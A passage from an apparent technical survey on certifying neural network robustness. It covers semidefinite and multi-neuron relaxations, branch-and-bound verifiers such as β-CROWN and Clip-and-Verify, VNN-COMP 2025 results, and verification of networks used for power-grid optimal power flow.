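If the relaxation is exact, its optimal matrix can have rank one, so storing every entry is wasteful. In 2003, Burer and Monteiro proposed writing the matrix as M = YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns, and optimising over Y. This product is positive semidefinite for every Y, so the solver no longer has to enforce that condition. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) applies this factorisation to the standard SDP.

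Zhang and colleagues extended the low-rank factorization to the doubly non-negative relaxation, using a factor Y with two columns. This reduces the number of unknowns for a matrix with n rows from about n²/2 to 2n. They tested the method on 100 networks with random weights, each with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and computed the true minimum with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). It matched the true minimum in 95% of the instances, while the standard SDP left large gaps. On other small networks, some wider and some deeper, the low-rank method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of instances, depending on the network's shape.

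The factorised problem isn't convex, however, so a solver can stop at a local minimum whose value may be too high to be a lower bound. This is easiest to see when Y has one column, because the solver then searches over actual states. In the two-neuron example, it could stop at x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0, where both neurons are off and small changes to the inputs leave the margin unchanged. If the margin's constant term is 1.5, the margin there is also 1.5, but the true minimum is −0.5. Treating 1.5 as a lower bound would certify an unsafe system. More columns give the solver more directions to improve in, but two columns are not always enough.

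The dual problem can supply the missing proof of global optimality. Each constraint has a multiplier, and S is the objective matrix minus the constraint matrices weighted by their multipliers. If S is positive semidefinite, the multipliers give a valid dual bound. If SY = 0 as well, and only constraints that hold with equality have nonzero multipliers, this bound equals the objective value at YYᵀ, so the local solution is a global minimum of the relaxation.

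For the standard SDP, only one set of multipliers can satisfy these conditions at a local solution, provided that no neuron's sum is exactly zero. Solving a linear system gives these multipliers, and the sign of the smallest eigenvalue of S then shows whether the proof succeeds. For the doubly non-negative relaxation, several sets of multipliers satisfy the conditions because many entries of M are zero at the same time. The solver may return a set for which S has a negative eigenvalue, even though another set would complete the proof.

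Zhang and colleagues therefore search over all valid sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S. In their tests, this search never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of the queries, it ran out of time on a solution that matched the exact value.

The search for multipliers is a serious limitation because it is an SDP as large as the one that the factorisation avoids. Zhang and colleagues report that the run time of the low-rank method grows roughly linearly, but this excludes the time needed to prove that the solution is a bound. They note that the search can stop as soon as it finds any suitable multipliers, and leave a faster version to future work. All their networks were tiny and untrained, so it is unknown how often the doubly non-negative relaxation is exact on networks that people use.

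### A semidefinite bound without the large matrix

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen et al., 2025) uses an SDP to derive a formula and adds it to α-CROWN, so the verifier never has to solve an SDP. The method is for inputs in an ℓ2 ball, the set of points within straight-line distance ρ of the nominal input x0. α-CROWN computes its lines over a box that encloses the ball. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from x0 as the ball's surface, which can make α-CROWN's bounds looser by up to the same factor.

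Consider one layer of neurons, with ReLU applied to each coordinate of x, and a vector c of weights on the outputs. α-CROWN finds slopes g and an offset such that c·ReLU(x) is at least g·x plus the offset everywhere in the box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and computes a new offset b that is valid on the ball:

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + b

b = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖x0‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

φi = min{ci − gi − λx0i, gi + λx0i, 0}.

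Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and the bound holds for every λ > 0. The verifier adjusts λ together with the slopes, which adds only one parameter per layer.

We can check the formula with weak duality. The best offset is the minimum of c·ReLU(x) − g·x over the ball. We replace the ball constraint with the penalty (λ/2)(‖x − x0‖² − ρ²), which is never positive inside the ball, and the problem then separates by coordinate. For a coordinate with absolute value t, the terms that depend on t are at + λt²/2, where a is ci − gi − λx0i if the coordinate is positive and gi + λx0i if it is negative. Their minimum over t ≥ 0 is −min{a, 0}²/(2λ). We get b by summing the lower of the two minima over all coordinates and adding the constant terms.

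If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives b = −ρ‖φ‖, with φi = min{ci − gi, gi, 0}. No larger offset is valid for these slopes. For example, let x lie in a disc of radius 1 around zero and bound −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) from below. On the box, the upper lines of the two neurons give

−(x1 + x2)/2 − 1.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of −½ and raises the offset from −1 to −0.71. This raises the linear bound's minimum over the disc from −1.71 to −1.41, the true minimum. With 784 neurons instead of two, the offset would rise from −392 to −14.

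There is no such guarantee for other centres or for deeper networks, so the evidence is experimental. Chiu and colleagues compared methods on 200 images per network. The table shows the share of images certified and the average time per image for their largest CIFAR-10 network (65,000 neurons) and a small MNIST network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | Small MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% (73 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
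| α-CROWN | 2.5% (47 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) |
| α-CROWN with branching | 5% (289 s) | 36% (302 s) |
| α-CROWN with branching and cuts | 6% (286 s) | 41% (173 s) |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | 47.5% (about 1 s for all images) | 29% (under 1 s for all images) |
| LP for every range | too slow | 9% (75 s) |
| Low-rank SDP of Chiu and Zhang | too slow | 53% (0.3 h) |
| Upper limit from attacks | 72.5% | 54% |

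On the large network, SDP-CROWN certifies most of the images that any method could. Branching hardly helps α-CROWN there because too many neurons are unstable. On the small network, the low-rank SDP comes within one percentage point of the upper limit. It and α-CROWN with branching both certify more images than SDP-CROWN, but they take far longer.

Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks in these tests to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours some of the methods. This is why a simple product of Lipschitz constants can certify 47.5% of the images on the large network. Without such training, SDP-CROWN can leave far more images undecided, as it did on the MNIST network in the previous section.

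### When the relaxation is exact

A semidefinite relaxation can certify a network without being exact. But if its solution has rank one, it also gives the real input with the smallest margin, so it can also show that a network is unsafe. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) derives conditions under which the solution has rank one for the related problem of finding the smallest change to an input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

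For one neuron with a positive target t and a starting input s, the SDP is exact if and only if

ρ ≥ t or ρ < t/(1 − min{0, s/t}).

When t = 1 and s = −1, the output must reach at least 1 − ρ, so for ρ below 1 the input has to move by 2 − ρ. The SDP is exact when ρ is below 0.5. It is also exact when ρ is 1 or more, because the input then doesn't have to move. Between these values it is loose. At ρ = 0.8, for instance, the input has to move by 1.2, but the SDP's lower bound is 1.04.

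Zhang proves a sufficient condition for the SDP to be exact for a hidden layer with weight matrix W. Let tmin be the smallest entry of the target and let κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, which is large when some rows of W are nearly dependent. The SDP is exact if ρ < tmin/(2(1 + κ)) and every neuron's starting sum differs from its target by less than tmin²/(2ρκ). The condition requires clearly positive targets, neurons that are not too similar, and a starting point that is not too far away.

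With several layers, the SDP is usually loose. Zhang explains this with the function ReLU(ReLU(x)), which equals ReLU(x). In the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.4, the SDP gives the true distance, 1.6, for the single ReLU, but a bound of only about 1.43 when the same function is written with two layers. The final output must lie in a ball around the target, which is a convex set. When the relaxation treats the variables as vectors, the second layer turns this constraint into a nonconvex condition on the first layer's output. A point that is feasible only in the relaxation can then be closer than the real solution.

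Zhang's experiments on a convolutional network for MNIST images are consistent with this. He found a rank-one solution in every test that used only the first layer and in none that used two or more. The SDP is generally loose even for one layer in the usual robustness problem, which corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit.

Later results cover the usual problem for one layer under strict conditions on how neurons share inputs. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the semidefinite relaxation is exact for a single neuron, for inputs in an ellipsoid, and for inputs in a box when the weight matrix is diagonal, so each neuron has its own input. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, July 2026) extends the last case to neurons that share inputs in pairs.

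Their relaxation is a sum-of-squares (SOS) relaxation, the dual form of the moment relaxations for power flow. To prove that a margin is at least γ, it writes the margin minus γ as a sum of squared polynomials plus suitable multiples of the constraints. At order 2, the terms have degree at most four. Azuma and colleagues prove that this order is enough if three conditions hold:

- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
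- The shared inputs affect both neurons of a pair only through one common weighted sum.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs can still switch it on or off.

Any direct dependence of the margin on a pair's inputs must also be through the neurons' own sums and their common sum. The neurons ReLU(2x1 + x3) and ReLU(2x2 + x3), with inputs between −1 and 1, meet all three conditions. The pair ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2) does not, because the neurons combine their shared inputs in two different ways and have no private inputs. A fully connected layer with two or more unstable neurons also fails the conditions, since every neuron uses every input. The theorem is therefore of little use for most trained networks.

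For other networks, dividing the allowed inputs into parts and solving a relaxation on each can reduce the gap. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that this tightens both the LP and the SDP. In the two-neuron example, solving the standard SDP separately for x2 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 raises the lower bound on the margin from 0.09 to about 0.31.

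## Joint constraints on neurons and branch and bound since 2019

In the two-neuron example, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 in the real network, but the triangle relaxation allows it to reach 3. Adding the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 certifies the example by raising the lower bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, the true minimum. Splitting the neurons into cases gives the same bound without the inequality. Verifiers have used both approaches since 2019, and researchers have disagreed about which certifies more in a given time.

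### One neuron and all its inputs

The triangle relates a neuron's output to its weighted sum z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relate the output to the separate inputs in that sum. The first neuron of the example outputs ReLU(x1 + x2), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Since x1 is at most 1, the sum is at most x2 + 1, which is never negative, so

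h1 ≤ x2 + 1.

Exchanging the inputs gives h1 ≤ x1 + 1. The triangle's upper line, (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, is the average of these two limits, so the smaller of them is at least as tight. For the second neuron, ReLU(x1 − x2), the same argument gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the limits that contain x2 gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x2 + 1) + (1 − x2) = 2.

Each inequality involves only one neuron, but together the inequalities close the gap. The 2019 barrier theorem still holds because it covers only relaxations that describe a neuron by the weighted sum of its inputs.

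For a general neuron with weights wi, let Li be the end of input i's range that makes the sum smallest, and Ui the other end. Pick a set I of inputs, and let ℓ(I) be the sum when the inputs in I are at Li and all others at Ui. If ℓ(I) is at least zero but would turn negative if input j joined the set, then

h ≤ Σ wi(xi − Li) + ℓ(I)·(xj − Lj)/(Uj − Lj),

where Σ runs over the inputs in I. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the input ranges, describe the smallest convex set that contains the neuron's graph over the box of inputs.

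A neuron with 20 inputs can have about 1.8 million such inequalities, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A solver needs only one that the current relaxed solution violates, so it doesn't have to list them all. It sorts the inputs by how far each lies from Li, as a fraction of its range, and adds them to I, smallest fraction first, until the next one would make ℓ(I) negative. In the two-neuron example, the triangles allow the false point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with h1 = 1.5. There x2 is halfway along its range and x1 is at the far end, so x2 joins I first. The resulting inequality, h1 ≤ x2 + 1, limits h1 to 1 when x2 = 0, which excludes the point. Sorting n inputs takes about n·log n steps, and a refined version of the search takes a number of steps proportional to n.

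The advantage of the new inequalities over the triangle relaxation can grow with the number of inputs. For example, if a neuron adds n inputs between −1 and 1, and half of them are 1 and half are −1, its true output is 0. The new inequalities allow only this value, while the triangle relaxation allows anything up to n/2.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this result. OptC2V solves an LP and can use the full strength of the relaxation. FastC2V is a form of bound propagation that replaces a neuron's upper line with one of the new inequalities. On their test networks, FastC2V certified more images than the LP that uses the triangle relaxation at every neuron, which no earlier bound propagation method could do. Both verifiers were competitive with slower methods that relate several neurons, and in several cases certified more images.

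### Groups of neurons

Some gaps remain however precisely a relaxation describes each neuron. Take one input x between −1 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), margin = 0.2 + h1 − h2 − x.

In the real network, h1 − h2 always equals x, so the margin is always 0.2. With a single input, the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduce to the triangle relaxation of each neuron. At x = 0, this relaxation allows h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.3. Only a constraint that involves both h1 and h2 can exclude this point.

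kPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in the 2019 paper that also supplied the hidden layer of the two-neuron example, computes such constraints for small groups of neurons. It starts by bounding combinations of the neurons' sums. In the two-neuron example, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so both combinations lie between −2 and 2. The pair (z1, z2) therefore lies in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The axes divide the diamond into four pieces, one for each pattern of neurons that are on or off. Within each piece the outputs are linear, so the total h1 + h2 is largest at a corner of a piece. At every corner it is 0 or 2, and this gives the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 for the convex hull of all four pieces.

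A group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ pieces, and a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons contains about 166 million groups of three. A verifier therefore has to keep the groups small and use only some of them. PRIMA (2022), a successor to kPoly, uses overlapping groups and replaces the exact hull with an approximation that takes less computation. It also handles other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

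Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints only for a few chosen neurons and use ordinary single-neuron linear bounds for the rest. They choose the neurons with rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since those rules are meant to find neurons whose relaxation is too loose. The new constraints then tighten the ranges of other neurons, and the procedure can repeat. The resulting ranges are never wider than those from the initial single-neuron method.

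Adding the method to Marabou, an established complete verifier, let it solve 49% more queries than the standard version in 17% less time on fully connected networks for MNIST. This is good evidence that a few joint constraints can save Marabou more time than they add, but the tests did not compare the method with verifiers that process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

### What joint constraints cannot express

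In 2024 Baader, Müller, Mao and Vechev proved that no ReLU network computing max(x1, x2) lets the triangle relaxation give exact bounds over every box of inputs. Building a network to suit the relaxation therefore cannot always avoid loose bounds, even for a function this simple.

The simplest such network computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The inequalities over all of a neuron's inputs include ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. The theorem therefore limits the triangle relaxation, but not every relaxation of a single neuron.

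Mao, Zhang and Vechev later showed that multi-neuron relaxations also give loose bounds on some networks, even if the verifier computes the exact convex hull of every layer, or of any fixed number of layers at a time. The values a layer can produce usually do not form a convex set, so the hull passed to the next layer includes values that the layer cannot produce.

The network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x) shows how this happens. Its outputs (h1, h2) lie on two line segments, from (1, 0) to the origin and from the origin to (0, 1). Their convex hull also contains (0.5, 0.5). A second layer computes h3 = ReLU(h1 − h2), and the margin is 0.2 − h1 + h3. Since h1 − h2 = x, h3 always equals h1, and the true margin is 0.2. In the relaxation, h3 can be 0 at (0.5, 0.5), so the bound is −0.3 even though each layer's relaxation is as tight as a convex set can be.

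Mao and colleagues also found two ways to restore exactness. A designer can add a limited number of special neurons to the network, or a verifier can divide the inputs into convex parts. Two parts (x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0) are enough in the last example. Every neuron is linear in each part, and the bound is 0.2.

### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound makes such divisions automatically. It computes a bound for the whole problem and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the problem in two and repeats the calculation on each half. It can split the range of an input or split on the sign of an unstable neuron's sum, which makes the neuron stable in each half.

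In the two-neuron example, the bound for the whole problem is −0.5. If z1 is negative, h1 is zero and h2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If z1 is non-negative, h1 equals x1 + x2, but h2 still has its triangle, and the bound remains −0.5. Splitting this case by the sign of z2 gives two more cases:

| Case | Outputs | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| z1 negative | h1 = 0, h2 ≤ 2 | 0.5 |
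| z1 non-negative, z2 negative | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| z1 non-negative, z2 non-negative | h1 + h2 = 2·x1 | 0.5 |

The three cases cover all inputs, so the network is certified. The verifier computed five bounds in total, one for each of these cases, one for the whole problem and one for the case that it later split.

Fixing a neuron's sign also restricts the inputs, and a verifier that ignores this restriction can get a poor bound. For the same two neurons, the margin 0.5 + h1 + h2 − x1 from the section on linear relaxations simplifies to 0.5 + x1 when both neurons are on. Over the full range of inputs, the minimum of 0.5 + x1 is −0.5, at x1 = −1. But the neurons cannot both be on there, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 add up to −2, so at least one of them is negative.

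β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced, includes the restriction in bound propagation through multipliers. In this case both sums must be non-negative, so for any β1, β2 ≥ 0 the expression

0.5 + x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

is at most the margin. With β1 = β2 = 0.5 the inputs cancel, and the bound is 0.5. By weak duality, any other non-negative multipliers also give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve them by gradient ascent together with the slopes of the lower lines.

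In a deep network, the backward pass subtracts βz when it reaches a neuron fixed as on, or adds βz if the neuron is fixed as off, then continues through the earlier layers as usual. The calculation differs between cases only in its signs and multipliers, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. An LP solver could also handle the split constraints, but would need a separate run for each case.

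The choice of which neuron to split affects how many cases the search needs. Splitting a neuron that hardly influences the margin doubles the work and improves neither bound. A lookahead rule tries several candidate splits and compares the resulting bounds before choosing one. Davis (2026) shows that FSB, one of the best existing rules, is a special case of lookahead. Adding lookahead to the verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN (which combines α-CROWN with β-CROWN) made both consistently faster.

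Wang and colleagues also stopped the search early to use it as an incomplete verifier. In many settings it certified more images than methods that cross the 2019 barrier with tighter relaxations. It also certified more than SDP relaxations in about a thousandth of the time. These results strongly supported the view that fast bounds on many cases are a better use of computing time than one tight bound. But branching hardly helped when the inputs formed a ball around an image and the network had 65,000 neurons.

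### Cuts inside the search

Joint constraints and splitting can also work together. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, gives every cut its own multiplier in bound propagation. For the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2 with multiplier λ, the penalised margin in the two-neuron example is

2.5 − h1 − h2 + λ(h1 + h2 − 2).

At λ = 1 both outputs cancel and the bound is 0.5, so no split is needed. The cuts can come from any source, but GCP-CROWN usually takes them from a MILP solver, which generates many during its search.

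A MILP solver can be too slow on large networks, so BICCOS, from 2024, derives cuts from cases that the search has already certified. Let b1 and b2 each be 1 when its neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the verifier has certified the case b1 = 1 and b2 = 0, every remaining counterexample must satisfy b1 − b2 ≤ 0. Some states that the network can reach violate this inequality, but the verifier has already shown that they are safe. A cut that involves fewer neurons removes parts of more of the other cases, so BICCOS tries to drop neuron constraints that the proof did not need.

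### Clipping the inputs

After a split, β-CROWN usually keeps the neuron ranges it computed before the search, because recomputing them in every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the ranges with linear constraints that the verifier has already calculated. On a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this update takes 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing the ranges can take 10 seconds.

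One source of constraints is the bound on the margin. In the two-neuron example, the upper lines give

margin ≥ 0.5 − x1,

which certifies all inputs with x1 below 0.5. Only the inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. On this smaller box, both sums range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, so the triangles shrink. A second pass gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4 and a margin of at least 0.1. The network is certified without splitting or a joint constraint.

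Splits supply further constraints. Suppose that one neuron computes ReLU(2·x1 + x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the current case has it on. The inputs must then satisfy 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to use this for another neuron, whose sum is x1 + x2. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be at least −0.5, and the lower limit on x1 + x2 rises from −2 to −1.5. Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and minimises

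x1 + x2 − β(2·x1 + x2)

over the original box. The minimum is −|1 − 2β| − |1 − β|, which is highest at β = 0.5, where it equals −0.5. This is the exact lower limit under the constraint.

With one constraint, the best multiplier is either zero or a value at which a coefficient becomes zero, here 0.5 or 1. The program can find it by sorting these values. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time, which may stop short of the best bound but still gives a valid one. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, while an LP solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007 respectively.

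Zhou and colleagues tested cuts and clipping on image classifiers from earlier competitions, running the methods on the same hardware. The table gives the number of instances each method certified and its average time. The last row gives the largest number that any method could certify.

| Method | oval22 | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 (29 s) | 60 (9.2 s) | 119 (8.2 s) | 135 (8.7 s) |
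| BICCOS | 25 (32 s) | 63 (16.7 s) | 121 (8.8 s) | 138 (9.7 s) |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 (28 s) | 63 (6.1 s) | 126 (6.6 s) | 140 (9.5 s) |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 (46 s) | 64 (11.8 s) | 131 (8.2 s) | 144 (10.5 s) |
| Upper limit | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

Cuts help more than clipping on oval22, but clipping helps more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks are much larger than the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Using both certifies the most instances on all four benchmarks. The average times are hard to compare because they include only certified instances, so a method that also certifies a few difficult instances can have a longer average even if it is no slower on the easy ones.

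On oval22, GCP-CROWN with cuts from a MILP solver certified as many instances as BICCOS but took twice as long, 64 seconds on average. MN-BaB, which uses multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound, certified 19 instances in the 2022 competition, taking 137 seconds each. It certified almost as many as plain β-CROWN but took nearly five times as long, although on different hardware.

### Number of cases and time per case

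The total time of a search is the number of cases multiplied by the average time per case. A tighter relaxation usually reduces the number of cases but increases the time per case, so it saves time only if the number of cases falls by a larger factor than the time per case rises.

Zhou and colleagues report the number of cases and the total time for three benchmarks on which the verifier splits the inputs. The first concerns the stability of neural network controllers, ACAS Xu concerns collision avoidance for aircraft, and NN4Sys contains networks for databases and video streaming. The last column is the total time divided by the number of cases.

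| Benchmark | Method | Cases | Total time | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | α,β-CROWN | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.8 µs |
| | relaxed clipping | 66.4 million | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| | complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 16 µs |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 7.2 million | 281 s | 39 µs |
| | relaxed clipping | 2.6 million | 150 s | 59 µs |
| | complete clipping | 1.5 million | 169 s | 110 µs |
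| NN4Sys | α,β-CROWN | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
| | relaxed clipping | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| | complete clipping | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

(The relaxed version here clips each half after a split instead of clipping the whole case before it. The times per case are so short because the processor handles many cases in parallel.)

Relaxed clipping saves time on all three benchmarks. On the controller benchmark, complete clipping reduces the number of cases by a factor of 27, but each case takes about 20 times as long, so the total time falls by only 27%. On NN4Sys, it halves the number of cases but almost quadruples the time per case, so the search takes 80% longer than without clipping. Fewer cases are therefore weak evidence of a faster verifier if the paper does not also report the time.

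Complete clipping, the stronger method, can still finish proofs that relaxed clipping can't finish in time. Zhou and colleagues also verified the stability of a controller for a small drone over a large region of states, with a time limit of three days. α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

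Joint constraints help most when the relaxation is loose in many independent parts of a network. Suppose a network contains 20 copies of the two-neuron example, and its margin is the sum of their margins. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.5 per copy, or −10 in total. Adding one joint inequality per copy raises the total to 10. A verifier that only splits neurons needs three cases to raise one copy's bound to 0.5, and it has to do this for 11 copies before the total becomes positive. That takes 3¹¹ = 177,147 cases, and every two copies added to the network would triple that number.

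Splitting works better when a few neurons account for most of the gap, or when no joint constraint of manageable size can remove it, as in the two-layer example above. Its bound also improves steadily with more computing time, while a fixed relaxation gives only one bound. Real networks often have both kinds of looseness, which may explain why the hybrids certify the most in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

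### Results of the verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests whole programs rather than separate techniques. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, with no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100, and the others received proportional scores.

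These are the four highest scores on the regular benchmarks:

| Tool | Score | Certified | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |

(The certified counts for NeuralSAT and CORA include some false certificates.)

α,β-CROWN has won every contest from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, who belong to the group that develops it. The 2025 version included Clip-and-Verify, the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and a MILP solver for smaller networks. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records which combinations of splits lead to a contradiction. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on bound propagation on graphics processors within branch and bound. This supports the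 case for fast bounds and many splits, although the winner adds joint constraints where they help.

α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT depends heavily on four of the 16 benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed all four, one of them with outside collaborators. On the other twelve, α,β-CROWN scored a total of 1,199 and NeuralSAT 1,178. Tuning may also affect the ranking, because the participants chose their own settings before the organisers published the final tests. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues report that tool authors again supplied the settings for the 2026 contest in Lisbon.

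α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. This overstates how close the problem is to being solved, since 1,080 instances come from a single benchmark with small networks that classify sentences, and the program solved all of them. The 124 unsolved instances all involve image classifiers: 71 on CIFAR-100, 27 on a set of fully connected networks, 25 on TinyImageNet and one on an indoor robotics benchmark. The scoring does not distinguish between timeouts, crashes and inconclusive answers.

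Verifiers have improved on older benchmarks such as ACAS Xu, which has 186 instances on networks with 300 neurons each. The first verifiers took from seconds to days on these instances, or did not finish. In 2025 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The largest network in the contest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet16 instances, certifying 17 and refuting one. But some of these instances allow changes to only a single pixel, which may leave most neurons stable. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN solved 125 of 200 instances, more than any other tool. That benchmark excluded images that a simple bound could certify or an attack could break, so only difficult instances remained. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor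 of whether a verifier will finish. The size of the allowed input changes, the number of neurons they make unstable and the type of activation function can matter more.

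## Neural networks in grid operation checked against linear physics

Operators want neural networks that solve OPF because they have to solve it so often. Planning a grid over several years, or estimating the risks of the next few hours, can require solving it tens or hundreds of thousands of times for different demands. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) notes that a trained network can produce a near-optimal solution for a large grid in milliseconds. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) also covers security-constrained OPF, in which the generator outputs must also be safe after a component fails. Other networks only classify an operating state as safe or unsafe.

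These networks can overload lines far more than tests show. Venzke and colleagues trained several for a 118-bus grid. On test data, the largest line overload averaged 1.35 MW per case, but the worst overload they computed over all allowed demands was 510.8 MW. The grid has 99 loads, so even if each could only be high or low, there would be 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) combinations, far more than any test set can cover.

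### Classifying states as safe or unsafe

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, present what they believe are the first formal guarantees for neural networks in power systems. Their classifier has one output for "safe" (y1) and one for "unsafe" (y2). It picks the label with the larger output and treats a tie as unsafe. They start from a state that the classifier labels safe, let each input change by at most ε, and minimise the margin y1 − y2 with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A positive minimum proves that the classifier labels every state in that range safe.

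If the minimum is negative, the solver also returns an input on which the classifier changes its answer. With images, such a change is an error, because a slightly altered 8 is still an 8, but on a grid the new answer may be correct, because a small increase in demand can push a safe state over a limit. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore compute the true class of the new state and count the state as an adversarial example only if the classifier is wrong. They tested the method on grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses. Retraining on the adversarial examples made the classifier for the 9-bus grid more accurate and more robust.

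### Three worst cases for DC-OPF

The 2020 study by Venzke and colleagues covers networks that predict solutions of DC-OPF, the version of OPF that uses the DC approximation. The network receives the demands and predicts the output of every generator except one. This last one, the slack generator, supplies whatever is missing. The study defines three worst-case measures:

- Violation is the largest amount by which a generator or line exceeds its limit.
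- Distance is the largest difference between a generator's predicted and optimal output, as a share of its range.
- Sub-optimality is the largest extra cost compared with the optimum.

The two generators from the earlier example on predicted prices show all three. A costs 10 per unit, B costs 30, and each can produce up to 2 units. Let demand d vary between 1 and 3. The optimum uses B only when demand exceeds 2, so B should produce ReLU(d − 2). Suppose a network has learned 0.8·ReLU(d − 1.8) instead, and A is the slack generator. At d = 3, B produces 0.96, so A must produce 2.04, which exceeds its limit by 0.04. At d = 2, B produces 0.16 units that A could have supplied more cheaply, which adds 3.2 to the cost and puts each generator's output off by 8% of its range.

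These are the true worst cases. Testing the network at demands of 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75 would find no violation and an extra cost of at most 2.2. The extra cost can also be negative, as at d = 3, where the prediction costs 0.8 less than the optimum, but only because it violates a limit.

### Why linear physics keeps the problem a MILP

In the DC model, the flow on each line is a fixed linear function of generation and demand at the buses. The amount by which a flow exceeds its limit is therefore linear in the neural network's inputs and outputs. Adding the grid to the neural network's MILP requires only linear constraints and some binary variables to select the largest violation. The AC equations would add products of voltages, so the problem would no longer be a MILP.

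The other two measures also need the optimal outputs for each demand, which are themselves the solution of a minimisation problem. Such a problem within a problem is called bilevel. Because DC-OPF is an LP, Venzke and colleagues can replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Every limit has some unused capacity s ≥ 0 and a multiplier μ ≥ 0, and at the optimum at least one of the two is zero. A binary variable r and a large constant M express this in linear form:

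s ≤ rM, μ ≤ (1 − r)M.

This adds a binary variable for every limit in the grid, on top of those for the neurons.

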